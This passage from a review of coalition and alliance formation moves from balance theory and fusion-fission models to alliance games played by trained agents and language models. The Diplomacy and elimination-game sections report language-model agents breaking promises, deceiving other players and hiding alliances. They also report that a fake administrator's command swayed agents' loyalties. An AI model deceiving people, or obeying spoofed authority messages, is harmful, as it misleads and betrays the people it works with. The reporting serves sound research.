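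Structural balance theory, which grew out of the psychologist Fritz Heider's work in the 1940s, distinguishes balanced triangles from unbalanced ones, which are under strain. Such a triangle is balanced if the product of its three signs is positive, which happens with three mutual friends or with two friends who share an enemy. Three mutual enemies give a negative product. In 1956 Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary proved that if every pair has a relation and every triangle is balanced, the population forms either one friendly bloc or two blocs with friends inside each and enemies across. This follows from dividing the population into any one actor and its friends on one side and its enemies on the other. Any two of its friends must be friends with each other, because otherwise the three would form an unbalanced triangle. For the same reason, any two of its enemies must be friends with each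 other, and each of its friends must be an enemy of each of its enemies.

A third bloc can relieve the strain. Florian and Galam point out that if the three enemies each stand alone, the energy falls to −3 and every propensity is satisfied. More blocs do not help an actor whose two friends are enemies. If A likes B and C at +1 each while B and C dislike each other at −1, the lowest possible energy is 0, which occurs when all three are together or when A sides with either B or C. No partition satisfies all three propensities, because each one separates friends or unites enemies. An agent that works well with two rivals is in this position.

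In a 1998 comment on the theory, Galam argued that the European data contained no frustration in the physicists' sense, because they produced well-defined minima instead of a large number of ties. His later figures with Florian are evidence against this. In them, a partition into three blocs had a lower energy than the two-bloc solution. That would have been impossible if the two blocs had put all friends together and all enemies apart, so the two-bloc solution must have left some relations unsatisfied. By Cartwright and Harary's theorem, the data were therefore unbalanced. A population can settle into stable blocs even when some of its members are with enemies or apart from friends.

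Galam's own model explains how a larger contest can keep such tensions in check. He gives each pair the propensity

$$p_{ij}=G_{ij}+\epsilon_i\epsilon_jJ_{ij}.$$

Here $G_{ij}$ is the pair's private liking or dislike, $\epsilon_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on which world bloc country $i$ naturally belongs to, and $J_{ij}$ is a positive benefit from exchange. On his account, $J$ outweighed $G$ during the Cold War, so private quarrels did not affect alignment. Suppose three members of one bloc dislike one another at $G=-1$ but gain $J=3$ from the alliance. Each pair then has a propensity of $+2$, so the three stay together. If the bloc dissolves and $J$ drops to 0, each pair's propensity falls to $-1$ and the three become mutual enemies.

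Galam uses this reasoning to explain why Eastern Europe fragmented after the Warsaw Pact ended while the West stayed stable. He applied the model after the event, so this shows only that the model can fit what happened. In *Spontaneous coalition forming*, he argues more generally that countries' private relations would keep them shifting between coalitions if larger alliances did not hold them in place. *The Stabilizing Role of Global Alliances in the Dynamics of Coalition Forming* (2013) extends the argument to countries that look beyond their next move. Short-sighted countries may stop at a local minimum, but far-sighted ones keep moving because they know they can reach a better arrangement. If their interests compete, they never settle, so greater foresight does not necessarily make alliances more stable.

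### Alliances that lag behind a threat

The next example is hypothetical and has no published source. Four agents, A, B, C and D, each have size 1. A and B attract each other with a propensity of +2, as do C and D, and every other pair repels with a propensity of −1. A common threat, such as an attacker that targets all four agents, adds $h$ to the propensity of every pair.

Suppose the agents start as two blocs, AB and CD, and the threat grows from zero. Four pairs are separated, each with a propensity of $h-1$, so the energy is $4(h-1)$. A single bloc has no separated pairs and an energy of 0, so it is better once $h$ exceeds 1. But A gets $2+h$ from being with B and would get only $2(h-1)$ from joining C and D, so it does not switch until $h$ exceeds 4. When A moves, B is left alone and follows at once.

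If the threat then fades, the agents do not separate at the point where they united. Each member of the united bloc gets $2+h+2(h-1)=3h$ from the other three, while an agent alone gets 0, so no agent leaves until $h$ falls below 0. The bloc therefore survives the end of the threat. It splits only if something makes every relationship worse than it was originally, such as a shortage that sets all four agents against one another. One agent then leaves, and its old partner soon joins it.

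| Threat $h$ | Energy of AB and CD | Energy after A alone has switched | Energy of one bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −8 | −3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 16 | 15 | 0 |

At $h=2$ the united bloc is far better than two blocs, but to unite, the agents must cross a ridge, climbing from 4 to 6. At $h=0.5$ two blocs are better, but united agents would have to climb from 0 to 1.5 to split again. Both arrangements are stable for every threat between 0 and 4, and which one occurs depends on whether the threat has been rising or falling. Alliances can therefore lag behind both increases and decreases in stress.

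The lag comes entirely from the rule that agents move one at a time. If A and B could move together, they would join C and D as soon as $h$ exceeded 1 and leave as soon as it fell below 1. The merge-and-split procedure would give the same result. Le Breton and colleagues study joint moves of this kind, in which part of one bloc transfers to another. They prove that with symmetric propensities, some partition is always stable against such moves. Because private negotiation lets agents coordinate joint moves, agents that can negotiate this way should respond to a threat sooner than agents that can only watch one another.

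Mistakes also shorten the lag. Galam describes landscape theory as a zero-temperature model, so no actor makes a move that raises the energy. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent might occasionally switch without a good reason. If A switched by accident at $h=2$, B would gain by following. A would also gain by switching back, so the outcome would depend on which acted first.

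Comparing groups under high and low threat could easily miss such effects. An experimenter who raised $h$ from 0 to 3 would see no mergers and might conclude that threats do not unite agents. A better design would raise the threat in steps and then lower it through the same steps, with control runs at constant threat. If the agents merged at a higher threat level than the one at which they later split, that would be evidence that their history mattered as well as the current threat.

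### Groups that merge and shatter at random

Fusion-fission models leave out likes, dislikes and payoffs altogether. In the version that *From old wars to new wars and global terrorism* applies to insurgents, a population of $N$ agents repeats these steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with a probability proportional to its size.
2. With a small probability $\nu$, shatter it into single agents.
3. Otherwise, pick a second group in the same way and merge the two.

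Large groups are therefore more likely both to grow and to break up. To find the sizes that result, let $x_s$ be the share of all agents that belong to groups of size $s$. In each step, a group of size $s$ shatters with probability $\nu x_s$. It merges with probability $2(1-\nu)x_s$, because the rules can pick it first or second. A new group of that size appears when two smaller groups whose sizes add up to $s$ merge. In a large population whose group sizes have settled down, losses and gains are equal:

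$$(2-\nu)\,x_s=(1-\nu)\sum_{r=1}^{s-1}x_r\,x_{s-r},\qquad s\ge2.$$

If break-ups are rare, about half of all agents are alone, an eighth are in pairs and a sixteenth are in trios. For larger sizes, the number of groups $n_s=Nx_s/s$ follows

$$n_s\propto s^{-5/2}\left[1-\left(\frac{\nu}{2-\nu}\right)^2\right]^s.$$

When $\nu$ is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the first factor dominates until groups become very large. Group sizes in that range follow a power law with exponent 5/2, so groups ten times as large are about 316 times as rare.

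The formula suggests that if a threat or a loss of communication makes groups shatter more often, the largest groups disappear but the slope for small and medium groups hardly changes. The decline steepens at sizes of around 40,000 when $\nu=0.01$ and around 360 when $\nu=0.1$. A researcher who estimated only the exponent could therefore miss a tenfold rise in the rate of break-up.

With only fifty agents and a break-up probability of one in a thousand, however, mergers will usually unite everyone long before the first large break-up. The single group then shatters, and the process starts again. *Robustness of steady state and stochastic cyclicity in generalized coalescence-fragmentation models* (Fagan, MacKay and Wood, 2023) examines both the steady pattern and these random cycles across a wider family of models. For anyone who monitors a few dozen AI agents, the cycles matter more than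 the power law, because a united population could break apart without any change in its environment.

### Insurgents, guilds and gangs

Víctor Eguíluz and Martín Zimmermann introduced this kind of model in 2000 to describe herd behaviour in financial markets. Neil Johnson, a physicist who has since run experiments with language models, and his colleagues later adapted it to war. They treated an insurgent force as a changing set of attack units, and defined each unit's strength as the number of casualties it would typically cause. *From old wars to new wars and global terrorism* reports that the severity of attacks in Colombia and Iraq followed a power law with an exponent close to the predicted 2.5. *Universal patterns underlying ongoing wars and terrorism* finds similar values for other modern wars, including Afghanistan. *Common Ecology Quantifies Human Insurgency* (2009), by Juan Camilo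 Bohorquez, Johnson and colleagues, develops the argument by comparing nine insurgent conflicts and also models the timing of attacks.

These studies inferred group sizes from casualties rather than observing the groups directly, and they assumed that a larger unit kills or injures proportionally more people. A good fit to the casualty figures supports the model and this assumption together, but it cannot show that real units merged and shattered according to the model's rules.

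*Human Group Formation in Online Guilds and Offline Gangs Driven by a Common Team Dynamic* (2009), by Johnson and colleagues, uses more direct data, the membership records of guilds in an online role-playing game and of urban gangs. A single model, in which people looked for teams that needed what they had to offer, reproduced the patterns in both groups when the researchers adjusted how tolerant people were and how widely their attributes varied. A rival version in which people sought others like themselves did not fit the data. This supports a specific reason for joining, which the purely random model lacks. It is also a reason not to assume that similar agents will group together, although a good fit is easier to achieve when two settings can be adjusted for each population.

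The main weakness of the power-law evidence is that many different processes produce similar curves, though *Universal patterns underlying ongoing wars and terrorism* presents this as a strength. The exponent stays near 2.5 if groups break up in other ways, for instance when some members stay connected. With several insurgent forces, or a home advantage in clashes, it still seems to fall between 1.5 and 3.5. Researchers can therefore expect a value near 2.5 without knowing the details of a conflict, but they can infer little about those details from finding one.

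A process without mergers or splits can give the same exponent. In a model that Herbert Simon published in 1955, newcomers arrive one at a time. Each starts a new group with probability $a$ and otherwise joins an existing group with a probability proportional to its size. The sizes of large groups then follow a power law with exponent $1+1/(1-a)$, which is 2.5 when $a$ is one third. An observer therefore could not tell from the final sizes alone whether the groups had fused and shattered or had only gained newcomers.

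Even the power law can be doubtful. Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Mark Newman showed in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data* (2009) that a roughly straight line on a logarithmic plot is weak evidence, because other long-tailed distributions can look much the same. Fagan and colleagues cite a similar caution by Remco Zwetsloot about data on violence. The problem is worse for AI agents, since most experiments involve dozens at most, and group sizes between one and thirty can hardly establish a power law. A log of which agents joined and left each group, and when, would be far more informative than a fitted curve.

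### Ties that change with experience

Landscape theory takes propensities as given, and the random fusion-fission model has none. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* (2008), by Sergey Gavrilets, Edgar Duenez-Guzman and Michael Vose, models propensities that develop over time. In the model, members of a group compete in pairs for status or mates. Others who notice a conflict may support one side, and are more likely to help someone they have a high affinity for. Affinity grows between individuals who win together and falls between opponents, and all affinities fade with time.

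Alliances in this model often appear abruptly instead of growing in proportion to conflict. They are more likely when the group is large, when its members are aggressive, when they notice one another's conflicts and can persuade others to help, and when affinities fade slowly. This happens because a shared victory makes mutual help more likely next time, which brings more shared victories. If affinities fade faster than new conflicts renew them, this feedback loop never starts. If new generations inherit their predecessors' social ties, everyone can also end up in a single alliance.

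The model implies that different kinds of stress can have opposite effects. Scarcity that leads to more conflicts gives allies more opportunities to help one another, while lost communication prevents potential allies from noticing a conflict. Losing memory would act like a rapid decay of affinity. This could matter for language-model agents that depend on memory files, because an operator who erased the files might dissolve an alliance without changing anyone's payoffs. But the model was designed for humans and other apes, and it does not show that AI agents update their affinities in this way.

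A more recent simulation varied stress directly, along with resources, population density and the network that connected the agents. *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, by the simulation's author, describes it and reproduces the abstract of the original paper, "Do AI Agents Trump Human Agency?", from *Discover Artificial Intelligence*. The simulation contained four types of agent with fixed rules: cooperators, defectors, free riders and "super-reciprocators", which amplify cooperation. Cooperation lasted only when a measure of resource availability reached at least 6. Populations with a density below 0.4 formed a strong consensus, while those with a density above 0.8 fragmented and competed more.

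The agents followed diverse strategies under low stress, and their alignment, a measure of how far their behaviour converged, broke down under moderate stress. Under high stress the population stabilised again, but with less individual variety. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the report that alignment settled between 0.28 and 0.37 in every scenario, a narrow range for such a marked change. The scale of the study is also unclear, since the abstract gives 157,097 iterations and the author's own account gives 157,000 agents.

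Convergence also doesn't establish an alliance, because the alignment score would rise even if every agent separately adopted the same response to scarcity. To show that stress had produced coalitions, the author would have had to record which agents helped which others, and whether they refused the same help to outsiders.

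## Alliance games played by trained agents and language models

Researchers have tested two kinds of agent in games that reward alliances. Some learned only from rewards, while others ran on language models trained on a great deal of text about human games.

### Why a third player matters

In a two-player zero-sum game such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so neither has reason to help the other. With three players, two can work together to gain at the third's expense, but each may then do better by betraying its partner.

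Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied a simple example called Odd One Out. Three players each choose one of two actions, say heads or tails. A player whose choice differs from the other two wins one unit, and if all three match, they share it. Suppose that C always plays heads. The payoffs to A and B are then:

| | B plays heads | B plays tails |
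|---|---|---|
| A plays heads | 1/3 each | A gets 0, B gets 1 |
| A plays tails | A gets 1, B gets 0 | 0 each |

A and B could take turns playing tails and average half a unit each. But whatever B does, A does at least as well with tails as with heads, and the same is true of B. If both play tails, C wins everything, and two agents that learned independently tended towards this outcome.

Hughes and colleagues define an alliance dilemma as a situation in which, once the other players' strategies are fixed, two players would both do better by cooperating, but greed or fear gives each a reason to defect. Of 1,000 random three-player games with two actions per player, 54% contained an alliance dilemma.

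### Contracts and negotiated teams

In a longer game called Gifting, three players start with five chips each. On its turn, a player gives one of its own chips to another player or discards it. The player with the most chips at the end wins one unit, and tied players share it. If everyone discards everything, each gets a third. Two players that exchange chips can get half each, but each would rather receive a chip and give nothing back.

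The agents used reinforcement learning, adjusting their behaviour to earn more reward, and soon stopped giving. When the researchers replaced one agent with a bot that copied another's moves, the copied agent learned to give. It could therefore learn to cooperate with a reliable partner, but agents learning independently did not become reliable partners by themselves.

Hughes and colleagues then let agents offer contracts that named a partner and an action for each side. If two offers matched, the game forced both agents to comply. Two agents with access to contracts consistently shut out a third without it. When all three had access, they competed to sign. In a weaker version, agents could break a contract but were penalized if they hadn't fulfilled it within six time steps. Agents played randomly early in training and broke most contracts. To keep them from learning never to sign one, the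 researchers made them propose random contracts during training. The agents first agreed not to give chips and later agreed to exchange them. Both kinds of alliance relied on enforcement that the researchers had built into the game.

Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) also made agreements binding in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, but studied how agents divide the reward. Each of five agents had a weight, and a team could earn a reward only if its members' weights totaled at least 15. A randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a division of the reward. If every member accepted, the game ended. If anyone refused, either another round followed or everyone got nothing.

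The agents trained on 500,000 games with 150 sets of weights and then faced 50 new sets. In groups of only trained agents, each earned 20.3% of the reward on average. A hand-written bot that expected a share in proportion to its weight earned 17.8% in the same positions, and a bot that used Shapley values earned 18.5%.

The trained agents' shares came close to their Shapley values, which depend on how often a team needs an agent rather than on the agent's weight. In a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 seats, any two parties have a majority, so all three have the same Shapley value. The usual illustration of Riker's size principle divides power by seats instead. The agents in this experiment chose their partners and bargained over their shares, but the rules required a team and guaranteed the deal, so no agent could betray another.

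Later research at Google suggests that agents can sometimes cooperate without a contract. VentureBeat reported that agents learned to cooperate when they trained against a diverse pool of others and had to adapt to them by trial and error. But an alliance may be harder to sustain, because a third player can try to win over one of the partners.

### A preference without a strategic reason

Agents can also come to prefer certain partners when the preference brings them no reward. Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025), in *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, trained eight red and eight blue agents whose colour had no effect on rewards. The agents collected three kinds of resource and could then interact. An interaction yielded a larger reward if both agents had collected a lot of the same resource.

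Each agent had its own neural network, which began with random settings and turned an image of the agent's surroundings into a move. Training made rewarding moves more likely. The network had no built-in concept of a group or preference for belonging to one. In the standard condition, about half of an agent's games included only agents of its own colour, and the rest mixed six agents of one colour with two of the other.

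To measure bias, the researchers stopped a copy of the agent from learning and let it approach either a red or a blue partner, neither of which could move. Agents preferred their own colour, even though both choices were equally good. They had had more rewarding encounters with that colour and had learned sooner to approach it. The bias faded with more training if the groups had any contact. The researchers then varied the conditions:

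- When agents never met the other colour, the bias was greatest.
- When the two colours were more alike, the bias shrank.
- When a wall let agents see the other group but not interact with it, the bias remained very strong.
- When the layout made most encounters cross group lines, the bias disappeared.

In another version, one agent of each colour was a worse partner because interacting with it froze both agents for longer. A single distinctive pixel identified each agent. When the extra delay was moderate, agents learned to avoid the bad partner in their own group more reliably than the one in the other group. Across 13 runs, the size of this difference correlated with the strength of the overall bias, with a coefficient of 0.63.

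This is a learned preference and not yet a coalition, since the motionless partners in the test could not coordinate with anyone. It suggests one way that lost contact could divide learning agents without any conflict. Köster and colleagues found that the bias appeared early and faded slowly, so it might also outlast the separation. The result applies less directly to language-model agents, which usually don't update their networks while they work.

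A companion study, *Perceptual interventions ameliorate statistical discrimination in learning agents*, examined the case where colour did indicate which partners were good. Most agents could not learn to choose partners by strategy, even after repeated interactions had revealed it. They would have earned more by judging partners on behaviour instead of colour.

### Diplomacy, from Cicero to general-purpose models

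In the board game Diplomacy, seven European powers compete for supply centres, the territories that sustain their armies and fleets. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit often needs another unit's support to take a territory, so a neighbour's help is valuable, but the rules do not enforce promises.

Meta's Cicero (2022) combined a language model with a planning system. The planning system predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's own, and the language model wrote messages to fit the plan. In 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average. A later analysis by Wongkamjan and colleagues, described in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), attributed this success mainly to strategy rather than communication.

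Diplodocus, another Meta agent from 2022, played a version of Diplomacy without messages, so players could signal an alliance only through their moves. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an expert player describes how Diplodocus committed itself to its preferred ally in the opening when it played Germany. The expert has adopted a milder form of this opening but is still uncomfortable with how strongly the full version commits Germany to one ally.

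Cicero and several of its successors needed training specific to Diplomacy. Duffy and colleagues instead gave general-purpose models a text description of the board and a list of legal moves. About a dozen models, including o3, Kimi-K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. After each round of negotiation, every player rated its relationship with each of the others on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. The researchers used these ratings to identify alliances, rather than which units the players supported.

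To measure betrayal, they used eight games for each of four models. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises, and another checked them against its next orders. Overall, France broke between 35.2% of its promises (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 51.2% (Kimi-K2). The rate depended heavily on the kind of promise:

| Kind of promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Kimi-K2 | Mistral-Small | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
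| Neutrality | 10.4% | 29.9% | 23.2% | 25.3% |
| Defence | 18.9% | 49.3% | 28.7% | 34.1% |
| Joint attack | 59.8% | 61.6% | 78.1% | 62.3% |
| Support | 65.8% | 71.8% | 76.0% | 74.4% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that models break the promises that would most restrict their freedom. Incompetence probably explains part of this pattern, because an agent can stay neutral by doing nothing but must write a valid order to support an ally. The game engine rejected 6% to 14% of orders, support orders were often invalid, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The judges agreed only moderately in a check of 50 messages. Under the stricter definition in *Fig* (2026), an agent betrays another only if it abandons an established arrangement, commitment or expectation and doing so is strategically advantageous.

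As a model gained supply centres, the other powers usually rated it more negatively. Except for Claude Opus 4, the growing model usually rated them more negatively too. But worse ratings do not establish that agents changed sides. France's six opponents ran on the same model, so each could have turned against a growing power without joining the others. Powers also tend to grow as a game goes on, so the effect of size is hard to separate from the effect of time.

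Alliances may also have restrained a strong player. o3 kept good relations with other powers even when it had a large army. It outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation but by only 0.65 with it. Duffy and colleagues had suspected that good relations made models reluctant to attack their allies. The results fit that idea, but there were so few games that the smaller gap could be due to chance.

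They also tested whether messages alone could change an agent's loyalties. They set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, told Turkey to win them over, and replayed a single round of negotiation 20 times for each method. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command shifted ratings more than twice as far as the most successful ordinary method. The other six powers all ran on Mistral-Small, so the result may be peculiar to that model. But every trial started from the same board, so the agents could evidently change their stated loyalties without any change in the balance of power. Researchers could test the effect of power itself by replaying the round with extra supply centres for one player and recording whom the others supported.

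### Pacts in elimination games

Agents in an elimination game need allies for a while but can't all win. In *Agent Island*, Murphy (2026) ran 999 games with 49 models. In each game, seven players with anonymous names talked in private, made public speeches and voted one player out in each of five rounds. The eliminated players then chose a winner from the last two.

Several alliances formed in one game that Murphy published in part. Two players, whose labels began with X and Z, agreed in the first round not to vote against each other. F and Q made a similar pact. By the third round, only these four and P remained. Q accused X and P of coordinating because they criticised other players in almost the same words, and P confirmed in its own speech that they had agreed on the criticism. X, P and Z then all voted against Q. According to Q, P and Q had agreed that same round not to vote against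 each other. F stayed loyal to Q but voted against Z, while Q voted against X, so the smaller faction split its votes.

F left next, leaving X, Z and P. X had made pacts with both of the others and now voted against Z, its partner since the first round. X had to break one of the pacts because the rules required it to vote against one of the two remaining players. Players face the same alliance problem in the three-player games, but here it arose because the group had lost members. P won.

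The private messages and votes together are good evidence of coalitions, but they come from a single game. Murphy leaves the question of whether clusters of collaborating models emerge to later work. Across the 999 games, jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own model's developer. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and indistinguishable from zero for Anthropic finalists. Since the names were anonymous, the jurors may have preferred a familiar style of argument without knowing whose it was, which would be correlated behaviour rather than loyalty.

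The developer lechmazur's *Elimination Game Benchmark* is similar, and combines public and private chats with votes and a jury. According to SourcePulse's *elimination_game by lechmazur*, the benchmark records how often each model betrays its allies and is betrayed by them. *A Game of Bots* quotes a log in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept an alliance secret and misled another player to influence its vote. lechmazur's *Multi-Agent Step Race Benchmark* also reports that large models often befriend partners and turn on them late in a race. Late betrayal makes sense when only one player can win, because the partner has little time to retaliate.

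### How much betrayal depends on the game

A model's betrayal rate in one game may be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. *When Agents Lie* (2026) tested three models in six games, with every agent in a group running on the same model. GPT-5.2 broke its commitments in 96.7% of trials of the Diner's Dilemma, where people who split a bill equally are each tempted to order something expensive. It did so in only 15.3% of trials of a Weakest Link game, where the smallest contribution limits what everyone gets, so a player gains less by breaking a promise to contribute.

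When agents broke commitments, they had usually described the deviation beforehand in their private plans. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, a game in which one player must accept a loss for the whole group to benefit. It had planned only 4.5% of its broken commitments in that game.

Models also differ in how often they deceive others in the same game. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knows which room is deadly and can warn the others or mislead them. GPT-5.6 Terra deceived them in 6% of runs, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every run. These rates measure deception rather than betrayal, because the agents need not have formed an alliance first.

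### Required, invented or imitated

The designers of these games supplied part of each alliance, and the agents chose the rest.

| Source | What the designers supplied | What the agents chose |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Contracts, with force or penalties behind them | Partners and exchanges |
| Bachrach and colleagues | A task that required a team, and binding deals | Partners and shares |
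| Duffy and colleagues | Private messages and a scale from enemy to ally | Promises, and whether to keep them |
| Murphy | Private talks and votes | Pacts not to vote against each other |

The pacts in Murphy's game are the clearest case of invention, because the rules provided for talks and votes but not for pacts. The language models may still have copied the idea from their training data. Murphy based the game on the television show *Survivor*, in which contestants make and break the same kinds of pact, and the models were probably trained on many accounts of the show. By contrast, the agents that Hughes, Bachrach and their colleagues trained had no text to imitate, and they formed alliances only when agreements were binding or breaking them could be punished.

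Duffy and colleagues argue that Diplomacy is too open-ended for a model to succeed by memorising games, but a model can still repeat familiar advice about alliances in a position it has never seen. They also suggest that a shortage of Diplomacy strategy in the training data may explain why models so often left their units idle. If so, the models had learned more about how players discuss alliances than about how they win. Prompts also had a large effect. More aggressive prompts cut Mistral-Small's share of idle orders from 58.9% to 24.1%, and *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites work in which prompts made cooperative negotiators adversarial.

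Historical settings make imitation harder to rule out. In *Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), seven copies of Claude Opus 4.6 play a version of Diplomacy set in China's Warring States period. Each has a persona based on historical and philosophical texts, some of which describe how rival states allied against a rising Qin. If the agents allied against Qin, they could be responding to its strength on the board or repeating the history in those texts. Researchers could test this by giving the Qin persona to a weak state and seeing whether the other agents ally against that state or against the strongest one.

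## How language-model agents choose groups, and how large a group can agree

Agents in Diplomacy and elimination games form alliances because allies help them win. In experiments without this rivalry, some researchers ask language-model agents which group they would rather join. Others have agents choose between two equally good options and observe whether the whole population settles on one.

### What a group is worth

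Dongxin Guo, Jikun Wu and Siu-Ming Yiu took the first approach in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*. They model the choice as a hedonic game. Each agent has a score between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A group scores as well on each skill as its best member, because one expert is enough to answer a question. If those best scores are $M$, $F$ and $L$, a group $S$ of $k$ agents has the value

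$$v(S)=\frac{M+F+L}{3}-0.15\,k^{1.3}.$$

The last term is the cost of coordination, which grows faster than the group does. Members divide the value equally, so each gets $v(S)/k$.

The model allows for mistakes by agents. An agent with an error margin of $\epsilon$ always prefers the better of two groups if the difference in its own payoff exceeds $\epsilon$, but it may choose either if the difference is smaller.

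The first of two stability theorems guarantees that a Nash-stable partition exists and that agents moving one at a time will reach it. The theorem requires that any two different payoffs for the same agent differ by at least some gap $\delta$, that $\epsilon$ is less than $\delta/2$, and that every move that benefits the mover also raises the total value of all groups. The moves must stop because that total cannot keep rising, as in Bogomolnaia and Jackson's proof.

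Guo and colleagues put the gap $\delta$ at about 0.08, so the error $\epsilon$ would have to be below 0.04. They estimated $\epsilon$ at 0.14 for Claude-3, 0.15 for GPT-4 and 0.22 for Llama-3, so the theorem does not cover any of the models they tested. An agent with an $\epsilon$ of 0.15 could leave a group for one where it scores 0.1 less, later return, and keep repeating this. The requirement is even stricter than they suggest. By their scores, one GPT-4 agent would get 0.182 in a pair with the other GPT-4 agent and 0.185 with one of the Claude agents, so $\delta$ is at most about 0.003 and $\epsilon$ would have to be below 0.002.

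Their second theorem relies on consistency instead of accuracy. An agent that makes the same mistake every time can still settle in a group, while one that changes its answer whenever someone asks may never settle. If an agent repeats its choice with probability $p$ on each of $K$ close decisions and with probability $q$ on each of $J$ easy ones, then

$$\Pr(\text{stable})\ge p^{K}q^{J}\gamma,$$

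where $\gamma$ is the probability that consistent agents reach a stable partition. For six agents, Guo and colleagues used $0.86^5\times0.98^{10}\times0.90$, or about 0.35. The observed rate was 73.2%, well above this minimum. But they had estimated the 0.90 from the same experiment, so the bound was not an independent prediction. With the theory's own minimum for $\gamma$, about 0.38, the bound falls to about 0.15, which almost any result would have satisfied. The calculation also assumes that an agent's decisions are independent of one another.

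### How often the agents settled

The experiment used six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. In each episode, the agents received a question and started out divided into groups in some way. In every round, they considered whether to change groups, and at most one could move. The episode ended when no agent chose to move or after 30 rounds.

The researchers ran 400 episodes with each of six methods. In their own prompt, Coalition-of-Thought, they told an agent to list each group's skills, look for complementary strengths, estimate performance, consider coordination overhead and then state a preference.

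| Method | Stable episodes | Consistency of preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | Not measured |
| Standard prompt | 41.8% | 0.64 |
| Highest immediate payoff | 52.1% | 0.71 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 |
| Majority vote over several lines of reasoning | 62.7% | 0.79 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 0.86 |

Stability rose with consistency, as the second theorem suggests. In one unstable episode with the standard prompt, an agent kept joining and leaving the same group, although nothing in its environment had changed. Larger populations settled less often. With the Coalition-of-Thought prompt, the stability rate fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

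Populations of only Claude agents settled in 81.2% of episodes. Mixed populations were less stable but answered more accurately, scoring 0.81 compared with 0.74 for the Claude-only populations.

### Agents that should have stayed alone

Guo and colleagues illustrate their formula with three agents whose scores for mathematics, facts and logic are:

- agent 1: 0.68, 0.30 and 0.40
- agent 2: 0.40, 0.65 and 0.30
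- agent 3: 0.30, 0.40 and 0.76

Agents 1 and 2 together have best scores of 0.68, 0.65 and 0.40, which average 0.58. Subtracting the coordination cost of 0.37 leaves the pair worth 0.21, or about 0.10 each. All three agents together are worth 0.07, or 0.02 each. The paper presents this as a trade-off between a wider range of skills and the cost of coordination.

The example leaves out the option of staying alone. Agent 1's scores average 0.46, and the formula subtracts 0.15 for coordination even in a group of one, so agent 1 is worth 0.31 alone, three times what it would get in the pair. Agents 2 and 3 are worth 0.30 and 0.34 alone, and no agent would get more than about 0.12 in any pair. The formula divides a group's average skill among its members as if it were money, so even without the subtraction for coordination, two equally skilled agents would have to be twice as skilled together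 as apart to do as well as they would alone.

The same problem affects the six agents in the experiment. The formula gives each agent between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, at most 0.19 in a pair and at most 0.05 in a trio. Groups of four or more would have a negative value. Every agent would gain at least 0.33 by leaving even its best pair, well beyond Llama-3's error margin. The only Nash-stable partition is therefore the one in which all six agents are alone, and agents with the estimated error margins should have found it easily.

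The rules let an agent work alone by moving to an empty group, and the final stability check included that option. Yet the average group had 2.1 members. In an episode that the paper gives as an example of success, a lone GPT-4 agent joined two others because its mathematical skill complemented their factual knowledge. By the formula, this cut its payoff from 0.57 to 0.04.

This is because the final check used the agents' stated preferences, not their calculated payoffs. The 73.2% figure is the share of episodes in which no agent said it wanted to move. The prompt asked agents to estimate performance and costs but did not give them the formula, so they may have reasonably concluded that a team would answer the question better. The experiment shows that prompts can make agents more settled in their groups, but not that the agents found partitions with stable payoffs. The researchers could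 check this by applying the formula to the final groups.

### The majority force

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2026), in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, tested whether agents can agree when neither option is better. Their 2024 preprint, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, describes the procedure:

1. Give half the agents one opinion and half the other, using meaningless letters as names.
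2. Pick an agent at random and show it a list of all the other agents with their current opinions.
3. Ask which opinion it wants to support, and record the answer as its new opinion.
4. Repeat until everyone agrees or time runs out.

The agents had no memory and received no reward, and nobody told them to agree. Labelling the options with letters mattered because models given "yes" and "no" strongly preferred "yes".

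Let $m$ be the share of agents that hold the first opinion minus the share that hold the second, so that $m$ is 0 in an even split and 1 if everyone holds the first. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is approximately

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left[\tanh(\beta m)+1\right],$$

where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number $\beta$ is the majority force. At $\beta=0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, it follows even a slight majority more reliably.

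Suppose 60 of 100 agents hold the first opinion, so $m=0.2$. If $\beta=3$, then $\tanh(0.6)$ is 0.54 and an agent chooses the first opinion with probability 0.77. That is more than the current 60%, so the majority tends to grow. If $\beta=0.5$, the probability is only 0.55, so the majority tends to shrink. The dividing line is $\beta=1$, and no majority lasts below it.

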